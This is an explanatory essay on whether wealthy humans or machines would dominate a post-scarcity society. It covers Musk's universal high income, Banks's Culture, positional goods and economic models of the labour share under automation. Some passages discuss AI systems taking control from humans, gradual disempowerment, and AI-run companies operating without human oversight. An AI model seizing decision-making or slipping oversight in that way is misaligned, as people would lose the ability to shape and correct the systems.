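# Would wealthy humans or machines dominate a post-scarcity society?

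## What are the rival pictures of a post-scarcity society?

A post-scarcity society is one in which most goods and services take so little human effort to produce that almost anyone could have them in plenty, though some things, such as land, would stay scarce. The idea is old. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) recounts that Karl Marx expected a stage at which machinery would replace direct human labour as the main source of wealth. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, wrote that AI and robots "will mean everyone can have a penthouse if they want". He recommended the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as a picture of that future. In them, people live in luxury while machines called Minds run nearly everything. Even if everyone could have a penthouse, those in charge could be the humans who own the machines, whether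 many or few, or the machines themselves.

### Musk's promise

Elon Musk has proposed a "universal high income", paid by cheques from the US government, for people who lose their work to AI. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* reports that another user of his social network X then asked who would get the penthouse suite if money meant nothing. Musk replied that everyone could have one, and that output would be "several orders of magnitude" above today's, which means at least hundreds of times as large. That much output could supply more apartments, but each building would still have only one top floor.

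A universal basic income, the better-known proposal, is a regular payment to everyone that keeps them out of poverty. Musk's version is meant to pay for a rich life. He also wrote that it would cause no inflation, because machines would add goods faster than the government added money. For example, if the cheques doubled the money in circulation while output rose tenfold, and people spent at the same pace as before, prices would fall to a fifth of their old level. Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls this possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". One problem is that people would need the cheques as soon as they lost their jobs, but the tenfold output might arrive years later.

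Musk went further over the summer. SpaceX's stock-market listing in June made him the world's first trillionaire, and Fortune (2026) noted that in the run-up he had been saying money would one day not matter. In July, in the interview behind The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said this would happen in ten years. He also said that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax" and that governments should simply issue cheques. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a cheque is only useful while money still buys things, but perhaps the cheques are for the transition before money ends. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, observed that Musk has said little about how the scheme would work. By late September, according to Hilotin (2026) in *Elon Musk*, he was at the White House promising everyone in the world better medical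 care than anyone in the room, himself included, could get.

A universal high income would give people money but no share in the robots. The robots' owner might well be Musk, who holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX.

### Banks's Culture

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes an invented civilisation of some thirty trillion people spread through the galaxy, most of them living on Orbitals, enormous artificial rings that circle stars. Its factories are run by computers that stay well below the level of consciousness, so neither people nor machines are exploited, and human work has become "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". In a talk excerpted in Language Log's *The future of AI*, Musk likewise said that people who want a job could have one "as kind of like a hobby".

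In the Culture, anyone may call a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. A machine usually carries out the result, most often the AI at the hub of the Orbital, which also runs transport and manufacturing. Humans take turns as liaison officers. They have even less to do aboard a starship, because the ship's Mind needs no crew, and Banks ranks them "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Passengers may suggest a detour to watch a supernova, and even the haughtiest ships at least pretend to listen. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says the Minds "govern the worlds" of the Culture. That seems the fairer description, because humans can vote but depend on the Minds to carry out the result.

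In Banks's telling, the Culture arose when ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that had built them, not from anyone handing out money. He also believed that a planned economy can outdo the market. Private wealth hardly exists in the Culture. Owning a starship is a status symbol for "the determined megalomaniac", and most people think it wasteful. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* lists Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman alongside Musk as declared readers of Banks, which is odd given how little place the Culture has for private wealth. Banks warned that the Culture "doesn't really exist" and that humans may never be rational enough to build anything like it.

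Musk forecasts abundance with machines in control, as the Minds are. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He hoped that an AI built to understand the universe would keep humans around because they are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that humans might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. In the July interview partly transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk predicted an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of". Asked moments later whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said it was unlikely and compared humans to chimpanzees.

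### The terms of the argument

*Full automation* is the point at which machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. It does not by itself bring post-scarcity, because there may still be too few machines or too little energy to run them. *Capital* is everything productive other than human work, such as factories, chips, robots, and AI systems that somebody owns.

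The *labour share* is the fraction of total income that pays for human work, and the *capital share* is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. If machines took over most of the work, the labour share could fall a long way, and it would then matter a great deal who owned the capital. A *rentier* is someone who lives on income from property rather than work. Today rentiers are a minority, mostly rich or retired. In a fully automated economy, nearly everyone who lived well would have to be a rentier or live on payments from one.

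An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, for instance by trading, hiring or running a business. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. An agent that faithfully serves one billionaire can be aligned while doing nothing for anyone else, so alignment is not the whole problem, though it is often treated that way.

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI systems have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most households still live on wages, so full automation remains a forecast, but the people building the systems now make that forecast in earnest. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" (quoted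 in Rogelberg's article).

### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

In one picture of a post-scarcity society, most people own a real stake in the machines, through their own shares or a public fund, and live comfortably on the income. In another, a few wealthy humans own nearly everything, and everyone else lives on wages, gifts or public benefits funded by taxing those owners. If output were hundreds of times larger, a small fraction of it could still keep everyone in comfort, but that comfort would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government strong enough to tax them.

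Both of these are *human-centred* societies, in which humans own most of the wealth and make the main decisions, and production serves human wants. The remaining outcome is a *machine-led* society, in which AI systems hold most of the wealth or make most of the decisions, and humans live alongside them, perhaps very well.

The tests in those definitions are who owns the productive wealth, who makes the decisions, and whose wants production serves.

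| | Who owns the productive wealth? | Who makes the decisions? | Whose wants does production serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide human ownership | Most people, directly or through public funds | Humans, with most people having some say | Nearly everyone's |
| Ownership by a few | A small number of humans | Mainly those owners | The owners' first |
| Machine-led society | AI systems, or humans on paper | AI systems | Humans', machines', or both |

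Ownership is the easiest to check, since share registers and tax records exist. Decisions are harder, because a person can sign a document without having decided anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard here, on which human agency is the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It runs from 0, no meaningful agency, to 1, strong influence. A shareholder who approves every proposal because she can't follow any of them would score near the bottom. As for wants, the evidence is in what the economy makes. An economy that builds homes and hospitals is serving people, and one that puts nearly all its output into chips and power stations may be serving something else. (It may also just be investing, and for the first few decades the two would look much the same.)

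The answers can differ even within a single company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes how AI, automated payments and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically) could together make a business that runs indefinitely with no human oversight. Imagine that a retired dentist owns every share in one. Its AI agents decide what to build, whom to trade with and where to invest. They send her 2% of the profits, which is enough to make her rich, and spend the other 98% on more computing power, which the company rents to other businesses of the same kind. A human owns this company, but the agents make its decisions, and its production serves the growth of machine businesses far more than her wants. Wealth statistics would still count her as rich and show no wealth held by machines.

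A society counts as machine-led if it meets either of the definition's two conditions, so an economy made up of such companies would be machine-led even though humans owned all of it. The Culture also counts, but only because machines make its decisions. Ownership hardly means anything there, and production serves humans lavishly.

### Who expects which

More people advocate wide ownership than predict it. Aaron Bastani's book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) argued that automation, renewable energy and synthetic biology could end scarcity of essential goods, given the right institutions. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) proposes a design for running automated production as a commons. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses the economist Julian Le Grand's "universal basic capital", which would keep private property and give every citizen an equity stake.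 Altman, who runs OpenAI, has supported both a basic income and a "Universal Basic Compute", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, expects something close to ownership by a few. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, has warned of a small group of the super-rich growing richer because they control the capital and the technology. The investor Vinod Khosla replied to Elon Musk that money will cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, traces that reply to a 2024 essay in which Khosla warned of a small elite thriving while the rest face instability.

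Musk expects machines to be in charge and says he has decided to "look on the bright side". Others see the same outcome as a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Jan Kulveit and colleagues coined the usual term for the slow version of that loss, "gradual disempowerment", in 2025. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies run by AI and owned by humans, faces the objection that such companies would speed up this loss.

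*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an intermediate outcome, a dual economy in which humans and AI systems both accumulate capital as long as the AI systems respect human property. It suggests that inequality among humans in such an economy might be fairly limited.

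## Could everyone have a yacht and a home?

Full automation would let machines multiply almost anything that people now make by working, including boat hulls, houses and most medical care. It would not lengthen the coast or add land in the middle of Paris. Status would stay scarce too, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Human attention is a less obvious case. If everyone wants an hour a day of another person's undivided company, then on average everyone has to give an hour as well, and no machine changes that sum. (An AI companion may do for some people, but not for those who want a human.)

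Most luxuries combine something machines can make with something they can't. A yacht needs a mooring and a house needs a plot.

### Seventy times richer

Suppose a 20-metre yacht costs $200,000 a year to run. Kubera, which sells software for tracking personal wealth, gives that figure for a $2 million yacht, using the common rule of thumb that annual running costs are about 10% of the purchase price. An owner who spends a fifth of her income on running the yacht needs $1 million a year. World output per head was about $14,400 in 2025, according to the World Bank, so it would have to be roughly 70 times as large for everyone to have that income. Even then, people would have to split the output equally and invest none of it.

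If output per head grows at a steady rate *g*, the wait is ln 70 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Yearly growth in output per head | Years until it is 70 times as large |
|---|---|
| 2% | 215 |
| 3% | 144 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 30% | 16 |
| 53% | 10 |

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% this year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Population is also growing, by 0.9% a year according to the World Bank, so the 2% row is closest to the present. The bottom row is based on Musk's expectation that money will stop mattering by 2036. For everyone to have a yacht by then, output per head would have to double about every 20 months.

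The $200,000 is probably too high. Breeze Yachting's *Cost of Owning a Yacht* budgets €40,000 to €70,000 a year for a 20-metre yacht that the owner handles alone, and €300,000 to €500,000 for a 30-metre yacht with a crew of four or five. At $80,000 a year, output per head would need to rise only 28-fold, which would still take 112 years at 3% growth or 13 at 30%. Lowering the annual cost from $200,000 to $80,000 saves three decades at 3% growth and only about three years at 30%, so the growth rate matters far more than the cost of the yacht.

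Robots would also cut the price of the boat. Wages and other crew costs make up half or more of Breeze Yachting's budget for the 30-metre yacht, and machines could do the crew's work, along with the cleaning and repairs. The arithmetic so far doesn't rule out a yacht for everyone, but it would take either explosive growth or a long wait.

### Where would the yachts go?

If everyone had a 20-metre yacht, the 8.2 billion yachts would stretch about 164 million km when moored end to end. The world has 356,000 km of coastline, according to Unbound Medicine's *World*, a copy of the CIA's World Factbook, so the line of yachts would be about 460 times as long as the coast. An equal share of the coast would be about 4 centimetres per person.

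Other totals for the coastline are much larger. Geographical (2016) attributes 1.16 million km to the same Factbook and 1.63 million km to the World Resources Institute, which would bring the ratio down to about 140 or 100. World Ocean Review's *How long are the world's coasts?* explains that the totals differ so much because a coast gets longer the more finely one measures it. Finer measurements include small bays that coarse ones skip, and a fine enough one would go round every pebble. The extra length is of limited use for mooring yachts, because they can't fit into the smallest gaps.

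But the open sea, divided equally, would give each yacht 4.4 hectares, a square about 210 metres on a side. Yachts also wouldn't have to moor end to end along the shore, because robots could build piers and floating docks. If each yacht were 5 metres wide and needed an additional area twice its own for channels and walkways, the whole fleet would fit into about 2.5 million sq km, roughly the area of the Bering Sea.

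Good moorings would run out long before yachts did, because far more people want to keep a yacht in the Balearic Islands than in the Bering Sea. Breeze Yachting estimates that a year's berth for a 30-metre yacht costs up to €100,000 in the Balearics, compared with as little as €20,000 in mainland Spain. Better services may explain part of that gap, but YachtBuyer's *How Much Does a New Yacht Cost to Run?* compares moorings to real estate and names location as the main influence on the price.

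### A house and the land under it

Homes are easier to provide. The world has about 1.8 hectares of land per person, or 1.4 without Antarctica and the ten largest deserts outside the polar regions. That land also has to hold farms, forests and roads, but a house takes up only a small fraction of a hectare. If people didn't mind where they lived, robots could build everyone a good home.

People want particular plots, though. A household that earns $50,000 a year in a popular city might face a price of $400,000 for a home, half for the building and half for the land. If every income there rises 70-fold, the household earns $3.5 million. If robots also cut the cost of the building by 90%, to $20,000, it falls from four years' income to about two days'. But the city has no more plots than before, so if households keep spending the same share of their income on land, the price of a plot also rises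 70-fold, to $14 million, which is still four years' income. The whole home falls from eight years' income to four, and further growth will hardly reduce it.

The constant share is a guess and could be too low or too high. People might spend far more of their income on location once everything else is nearly free. But land near offices would be less appealing if nobody had a job to commute to, and fast, cheap transport would make distant land a better substitute. Widerquist already sees something like the first pattern in the United States. He says the middle class has "a few more gadgets" than half a century ago but a harder time paying the rent, though he blames the unequal sharing of growth rather than the supply of land.

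A city can also fit more homes on the same land by building upward, and robots would make that cheap and perhaps fast. But planning law often forbids it, and the people who vote on the rules often own homes whose value depends on keeping new ones out.

Their objections aren't all selfish. A suburb is pleasant partly because it lies next to open country, and building another suburb further out cuts it off from that country. Relaxing the rules would therefore produce more homes but make some existing ones a little worse. A few extra houses need not spoil a neighbourhood, but with enough of them it loses what attracted the newcomers.

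### Positional goods

The suburb example comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, whose book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) named such things *positional goods*. People value a positional good, such as the best beach, partly because others do not have it or cannot all have it. Scholars have since used the term in several ways, and Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, went back to the book to recover what Hirsch meant. On Tyssedal's reading, the main feature of a positional good is that nobody can produce much more of it, at least for some time, without making it worse. Hirsch contrasted positional goods with the "material economy", which covers goods whose production can keep growing and services that machines can take over without customers noticing a drop in quality. That would include much of medicine, but not the company of a human nurse.

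Supply can be limited for several reasons, and all of them apply to yachts. Coastline is finite, a quiet bay is no longer quiet once two hundred boats have anchored in it, and a yacht impresses nobody if everybody has one.

When too many people want something scarce and anyone may use it, it gets crowded. When property rights or planning rules limit access, it goes to the highest bidders. If two homes come up for sale in a sought-after neighbourhood, the two households able and willing to pay the most will get them, so a household's rank in wealth matters, not the amount it has. Doubling everyone's income raises the prices but doesn't change the ranking.

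Another economist, Roy Harrod, had drawn a similar distinction in 1958, and Hirsch built on it. Harrod used "oligarchic wealth" for satisfactions that could never be available to the majority. His examples included living in the choicest part of New York and owning fine old paintings, but also mansions and private parks, which need a large staff. Robots could do the cleaning and gardening for a great many mansions, so part of what Harrod thought only a minority could ever enjoy would become ordinary, though homes in the choicest part of New York would remain scarce.

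John Maynard Keynes had been more hopeful. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only because meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs could soon be met, in the sense that people would rather put their energies into something other than getting richer. If there were no major wars and no great rise in population, he believed the "economic problem" could be solved, or nearly solved, within a hundred years, and three hours' work a day would be plenty.

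A sea view doesn't fit this scheme. Someone may want it for the light and the sound of the waves, without caring what the neighbours have. That makes it an absolute need by Keynes's definition, yet growth can't satisfy it for everyone. Tyssedal argues that one of Hirsch's central insights was that people who care nothing for status will still compete for something good in itself if its supply is fixed. There would still be more people than sea views even if everyone came to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", as Keynes hoped.

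The working week did not shrink to fifteen hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points to distribution, since hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. One of Hirsch's sons, the policy consultant Donald Hirsch, suggested a different explanation in reflections written 25 years after the book and collected in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. Privileged households in London, often with two earners, don't feel privileged because they compete with one another for house locations, road space and a limited supply of cleaners and nannies. Both explanations could be true. Robots would ease the shortage of cleaners, and of nannies if parents accepted them, but they wouldn't ease the competition for house locations.

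Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, agrees with Hirsch that the supply of some goods is inherently limited, but finds him needlessly gloomy about it. That seems right for most of life. A fixed supply only hurts people when they have no good substitute, and someone who can't have a house in the Hamptons, the fashionable stretch of coast near New York, can still enjoy a house by a lake. A society in which everyone had good food, good health care and a spacious home somewhere would have solved most of what now makes poverty miserable, even if people still competed for homes by the beach.

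### Would money stop mattering?

Musk argues that money will have no purpose once robots make more goods and services than anyone could consume. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying, "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services." On a podcast some months earlier, Musk had described money as "a database for labor allocation", a way of directing people's work that nobody needs when machines do the work.

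This is partly right. When something costs next to nothing to supply, collecting payment can be more trouble than it's worth, which is one reason most websites don't charge for each page. Food and clothing might become free for the same reason, and conceivably yacht hulls too. Money would also no longer serve to draw people into one occupation rather than another.

But money also settles who gets a berth. If a thousand owners want the hundred berths in a harbour, cheaper yachts make the shortage worse because more people will own one. Output is finite, however large it becomes, and people who want the same part of it need some rule for deciding who gets it. Prices also help people compare different uses of the same thing. A hectare of harbour could hold berths or a data centre cooled by seawater, and whoever decides, human or machine, has to compare what the two are worth. A single planner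 might do that without prices, as the machines in Banks's novels more or less do, but independent owners who trade with one another would end up with prices again, even if most people never saw them.

Donald Hirsch gave an example of people still paying for a scarce good when a related one is free. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it would put all its course materials online for anyone to use, but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. The materials could be free because they cost nothing to copy, but places at MIT were limited, and students kept paying a large fee for them.

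A society can choose not to allocate scarce things by price. Some local councils rent out harbour moorings cheaply, but YachtBuyer notes that these are rare and usually have long waiting lists. A queue is fairer to people without money, but it favours whoever joined first, and people often buy their way round such rules. Philip Hirsch, another of the economist's sons and a geographer who worked for years in Thailand, mentioned people corruptly buying places at prestigious schools there.

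Musk's "universal high income" would affect the prices of scarce and plentiful things differently. If the cheques doubled everyone's spending, including on moorings, the same moorings would cost twice as much, even while the price of boats collapsed. Shop prices could fall, as Musk predicts, while waterfront prices rose steeply. Widerquist's remedy is a well-aimed tax to restrain spending by wealthier people. If goods were cheap, such a tax might mainly lower bids for land.

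So Musk may well be right about groceries, but he is almost certainly wrong about harbour berths, unless some authority hands them out by another rule.

### Who gets the scarce things

One such rule would give everyone an equal share to start with. Donald Hirsch considered giving every Londoner a voucher for a fixed amount of road space each year, which the holder could use or sell. He expected poorer people to sell, because they lacked material things they wanted more. That reason would fade in a post-scarcity society, where nobody would need to trade a week in the best bay for food or a new coat. Vouchers might therefore spread scarce goods more evenly there than they would have in Hirsch's London. But someone would first have to take or buy the bay from its present owners.

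Without such a scheme, scarce things go to whoever has the most purchasing power. If a thousand households want the ten plots on a bay's shore and every income rises 70-fold, the same ten households can still outbid the rest, at 70 times the price. But suppose fifty households own the companies that make the robots, and their incomes rise a thousandfold while everyone else's rise 70-fold. A surgeon who used to earn enough for a plot has lost her job to a machine and lives on a universal high income. She is 70 times as rich as before and can buy nearly anything a factory makes, but she can no longer afford a plot. If AI systems can hold money of their own, she may be bidding against them too. Because her skill earns nothing under full automation, her purchasing power relative to others depends on how much of the machinery she owns or how much its owners are made to pay her.

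## Why might income stop going to workers?

Wages have risen over the long run partly because workers have had more and better machines. A driver with a lorry delivers more than a porter with a handcart. As long as every lorry needs a driver, companies that buy more lorries also have to compete for drivers, which pushes up drivers' pay. Once lorries drive themselves, companies can buy more of them without hiring drivers, so buying lorries no longer raises drivers' pay.

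### Why capital has raised wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, they say, returns on capital fell as more of it accumulated. For example, a worker can use only so many hammers, so as the rich accumulate more of them, each hammer earns less while workers' wages rise.

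They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases and charge a lot for water. If every owner keeps digging new wells, the desert eventually becomes a swamp. The owners then have far more water to sell, but its price has fallen so much that they earn less in total than before.

There is fairly strong evidence that machines have not been able to replace workers easily. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be an odd coincidence if they could. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Most inventions save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour is the scarcer of the two. If machines could have built more machines without workers, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the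 growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century. They had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped, although scarcity should have raised it. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that leaving out housing and accounting properly for depreciation reverses the pattern.

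### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. The usual formula for an economy where σ stays constant is

Y = [aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ.

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and *a* is the weight on capital. If competition makes firms pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, the labour share is

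(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − a) + akᵖ],

where k is capital per worker, measured so that it starts at 1. With a capital weight of 0.35, the labour share therefore starts at 65%. Suppose that capital per worker then rises a hundredfold:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 99.5% | 16% |
| Output per worker, compared with the start | 1.5 times | 17 times |
| Wage, compared with the start | 2.3 times | 4.2 times |
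| Total income from capital, compared with the start | 0.02 times | 41 times |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1, the two are *gross complements*, and accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income. If σ is 0.5 and owners accumulate a hundred times as much capital, their total income falls to about a fiftieth of what it was. When σ is above 1, capital and labour are *gross substitutes*, and accumulation raises capital's share.

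Wages rise in both columns. They rise more when σ is 2, even though workers end up with a much smaller share of income, because total income is far larger. In this formula, more capital never lowers wages, whatever σ is. Wages fall only if the technology changes so that machines can do things that only people could do before.

### When machines take over more of the tasks

*Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) uses a version of the formula that allows for this. In this version, output depends on many tasks that complement one another, such as providing food, shelter and transport. Machines can do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. As machines become able to do more of them, capital spreads over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer.

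Suppose σ is 0.5, there are a hundred machines per worker, and a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do. The table measures output and wages in units of what a worker would produce without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 80% | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| 90% | 55 | 31 | 55% |
| 95% | 87 | 19 | 22% |
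| 99% | 101 | 1.0 | 1% |

With the round numbers I assumed, wages rise nearly eightfold between 50% and 90% automation, because the tasks that still need people limit how much the economy can produce. Wages then collapse, and at 99% automation a worker earns only what she would have earned without any machines, even though the economy produces a hundred times as much. Different numbers would move the turning point, but the pattern is worrying because strong wage growth can come just before a steep fall.

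More capital would delay the fall in wages. With 10,000 machines per worker instead of 100, the wage at 99% automation would be about 2,550 rather than 1. So workers do well if the number of machines grows faster than the range of tasks they can do, and badly if it grows more slowly.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which machines can eventually do every kind of work. Alongside the necessary energy and machinery, replacing one person takes an amount of computing power, or *compute*, that may be very large for some work but is always finite. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

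He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its price. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is *supplementary* if its quantity can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of academic economists as possible examples.

Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people grew food, for example, the amount of food would stay roughly fixed while compute kept growing in the rest of the economy. Food would become so expensive that moving some of the compute into farming would be profitable. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck, but not to supplementary work, and people may continue to do some of that without machines.

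After that, output takes a simple form:

Y = A(Q + H) + N

Q is the supply of compute, and A is the output from one unit of it. H is the compute needed to replace the people whose most demanding work machines also do, and N is what the remaining workers add. Before full automation, people and computers make each other more productive, as drivers and lorries do. Afterwards, their contributions just add together, and hiring another person has the same effect as installing a few more chips.

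If compute can replace a worker, no employer will pay her more than that compute costs. Her wage tends towards that cost, or below it if she does supplementary work that employers haven't automated because people do it more cheaply. As the amount of compute grows, output keeps rising but wages no longer do, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

This could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. At the low estimate for the brain, 8.2 billion brains had about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. Compute would have to double 16 times to catch up, and about seven more times before Restrepo's formula limited the labour share to less than 1%. If compute doubled every year from 2023, that would take 23 years, or about 30 at the high estimate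 for the brain.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so they wouldn't collectively accept less outside it. But he notes that this argument fails if output also depends on other scarce resources. For example, AI companies might outbid the zone for farmland to build solar farms. He argues that wages and income from land combined would still rise, but workers who own no land might not benefit.

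He also extends the model to let AI do scientific research. New knowledge then makes every unit of compute more productive, which raises wages because they follow the value of compute. For example, if compute grew by 30% a year, wages might grow by 10% and output by 40%. Workers would get steadily richer while their share of income fell toward zero.

### Working out a wage

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, the low estimate for a brain, an employer could rent ten chips for $20 an hour instead. That would cap the worker's wage at $20 an hour, or $40,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

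The result depends heavily on the estimate. Restrepo elsewhere uses 10¹⁵ as the low end for a person, which gives $2 an hour, while 10¹⁸ gives $2,000. Brains may also be the wrong comparison, since a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a particular job. If a tenth of a chip could do an accountant's work, she could earn no more than 20 cents an hour for it. A plumber's maximum wage would also include the cost of renting a robot body, which might be most of the total.

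The price of chips matters just as much. If the rent on a chip halved every two years, the $20 wage would fall to about 63 cents after a decade. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute eventually levels off above zero because an extra chip can always produce something, but nobody knows what that price would be.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people will always have something useful to do because of *comparative advantage*. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its neighbour at making everything. It does so by specialising in whatever it is least bad at, which lets the neighbour concentrate on the rest.

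Suppose that in an hour an AI system can translate 100 pages or answer 50 customer calls, while a person can translate one page or answer ten calls. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to answer one call, it could translate two pages, while the person could translate only a tenth of a page in the time they take to answer one. If there were only one such machine, it should translate, and the person could earn a decent living answering calls.

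But suppose anyone can rent another copy of the machine for $5 an hour. A call answered by a copy costs 10 cents, so a person who answers ten calls an hour can earn at most $1. She still has a comparative advantage in answering calls and still has a job, but she can't live on the pay unless the things she needs have also become very cheap. Food and clothes might have, but housing might not.

Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but either side's gain may be too small to live on. Unlike Portugal in Ricardo's example of trade with England, machines can be copied when more output is needed. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and its costs set the prices. In a fully automated economy, the machines would be the larger partner.

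### Work that people want from people

A better objection is that customers sometimes want a human being. Restrepo replies that enough compute might make up for a missing human touch. He suggests that few parents would refuse the best available diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. That seems right about diagnosis, but it is much less convincing for a tennis match or a wedding singer, where the point is that a person is doing it. No amount of compute can replace a person in those jobs, so the cap on wages doesn't apply to them.

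Demand for things that only humans can supply could keep the labour share above zero permanently. If people spent 10% of their income on such things, the labour share would be at least 10%, no matter how many machines there were. If the economy grew to 70 times its current size, which is how large it would need to be for everyone to have a yacht, that 10% would be seven times today's entire output.

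As machines took over other work in the past, people spent more on what machines couldn't yet do. Bond and Kremens report that between 1998 and 2021 health care in the United States outgrew the whole economy by 26% and education by 31%, while manufacturing lagged it by 32%. But we can't infer from this how much people would have spent on human teachers and nurses if machines had been just as good and much cheaper. The 10% is a guess, and the real figure would depend on the tastes of whoever had the money. A few very rich owners might not want enough singers and nurses to employ everyone else, and machines with their own money might not hire any.

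### Does the speed of automation matter?

It is natural to think that slower automation only postpones the outcome. Bond and Kremens find that it can change the outcome too. In their model machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, so automation approaches 100% without ever quite reaching it. If all tasks are complements and people value leisure more as they get richer, the only possible outcome is that all income goes to capital if

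θ ÷ (1 − σ) > A − δ − ρ.

A is now the yearly output of a unit of capital in a fully automated economy, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and ρ is the return savers demand for waiting. The right-hand side reflects how fast capital can accumulate. Rapid accumulation protects workers because it makes people scarce relative to machines. If automation is slow enough, the labour share settles at a stable level even as the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero.

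Using American data from 1970 to 2019, they estimate that the right-hand side is at least 4.8% a year. With σ at 0.5, near the middle of the usual estimates, their formula puts the left-hand side at about 2.5%, so automation was too slow for all income to go to capital. The margin isn't large, though. At the historical pace, half of the remaining tasks would be automated in about 54 years. If the right-hand side were 4.8%, the condition would hold if this took less than 29 years, and AI companies hope to go much faster. Even if the condition held, workers' consumption would keep growing in the model, though more slowly than owners'.

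*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a reason to expect a low θ. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research; expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

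I find this persuasive for hospitals and governments, but less so for industries where a new company can start from scratch. Trammell and Patel expect much of the growth to come from start-ups designed around AI from the beginning. Such a company has no old departments to reorganise, though it would still have to deal with regulators and customers. An established rival that adapts slowly may lose its business to the start-up.

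### Could the labour share really reach zero?

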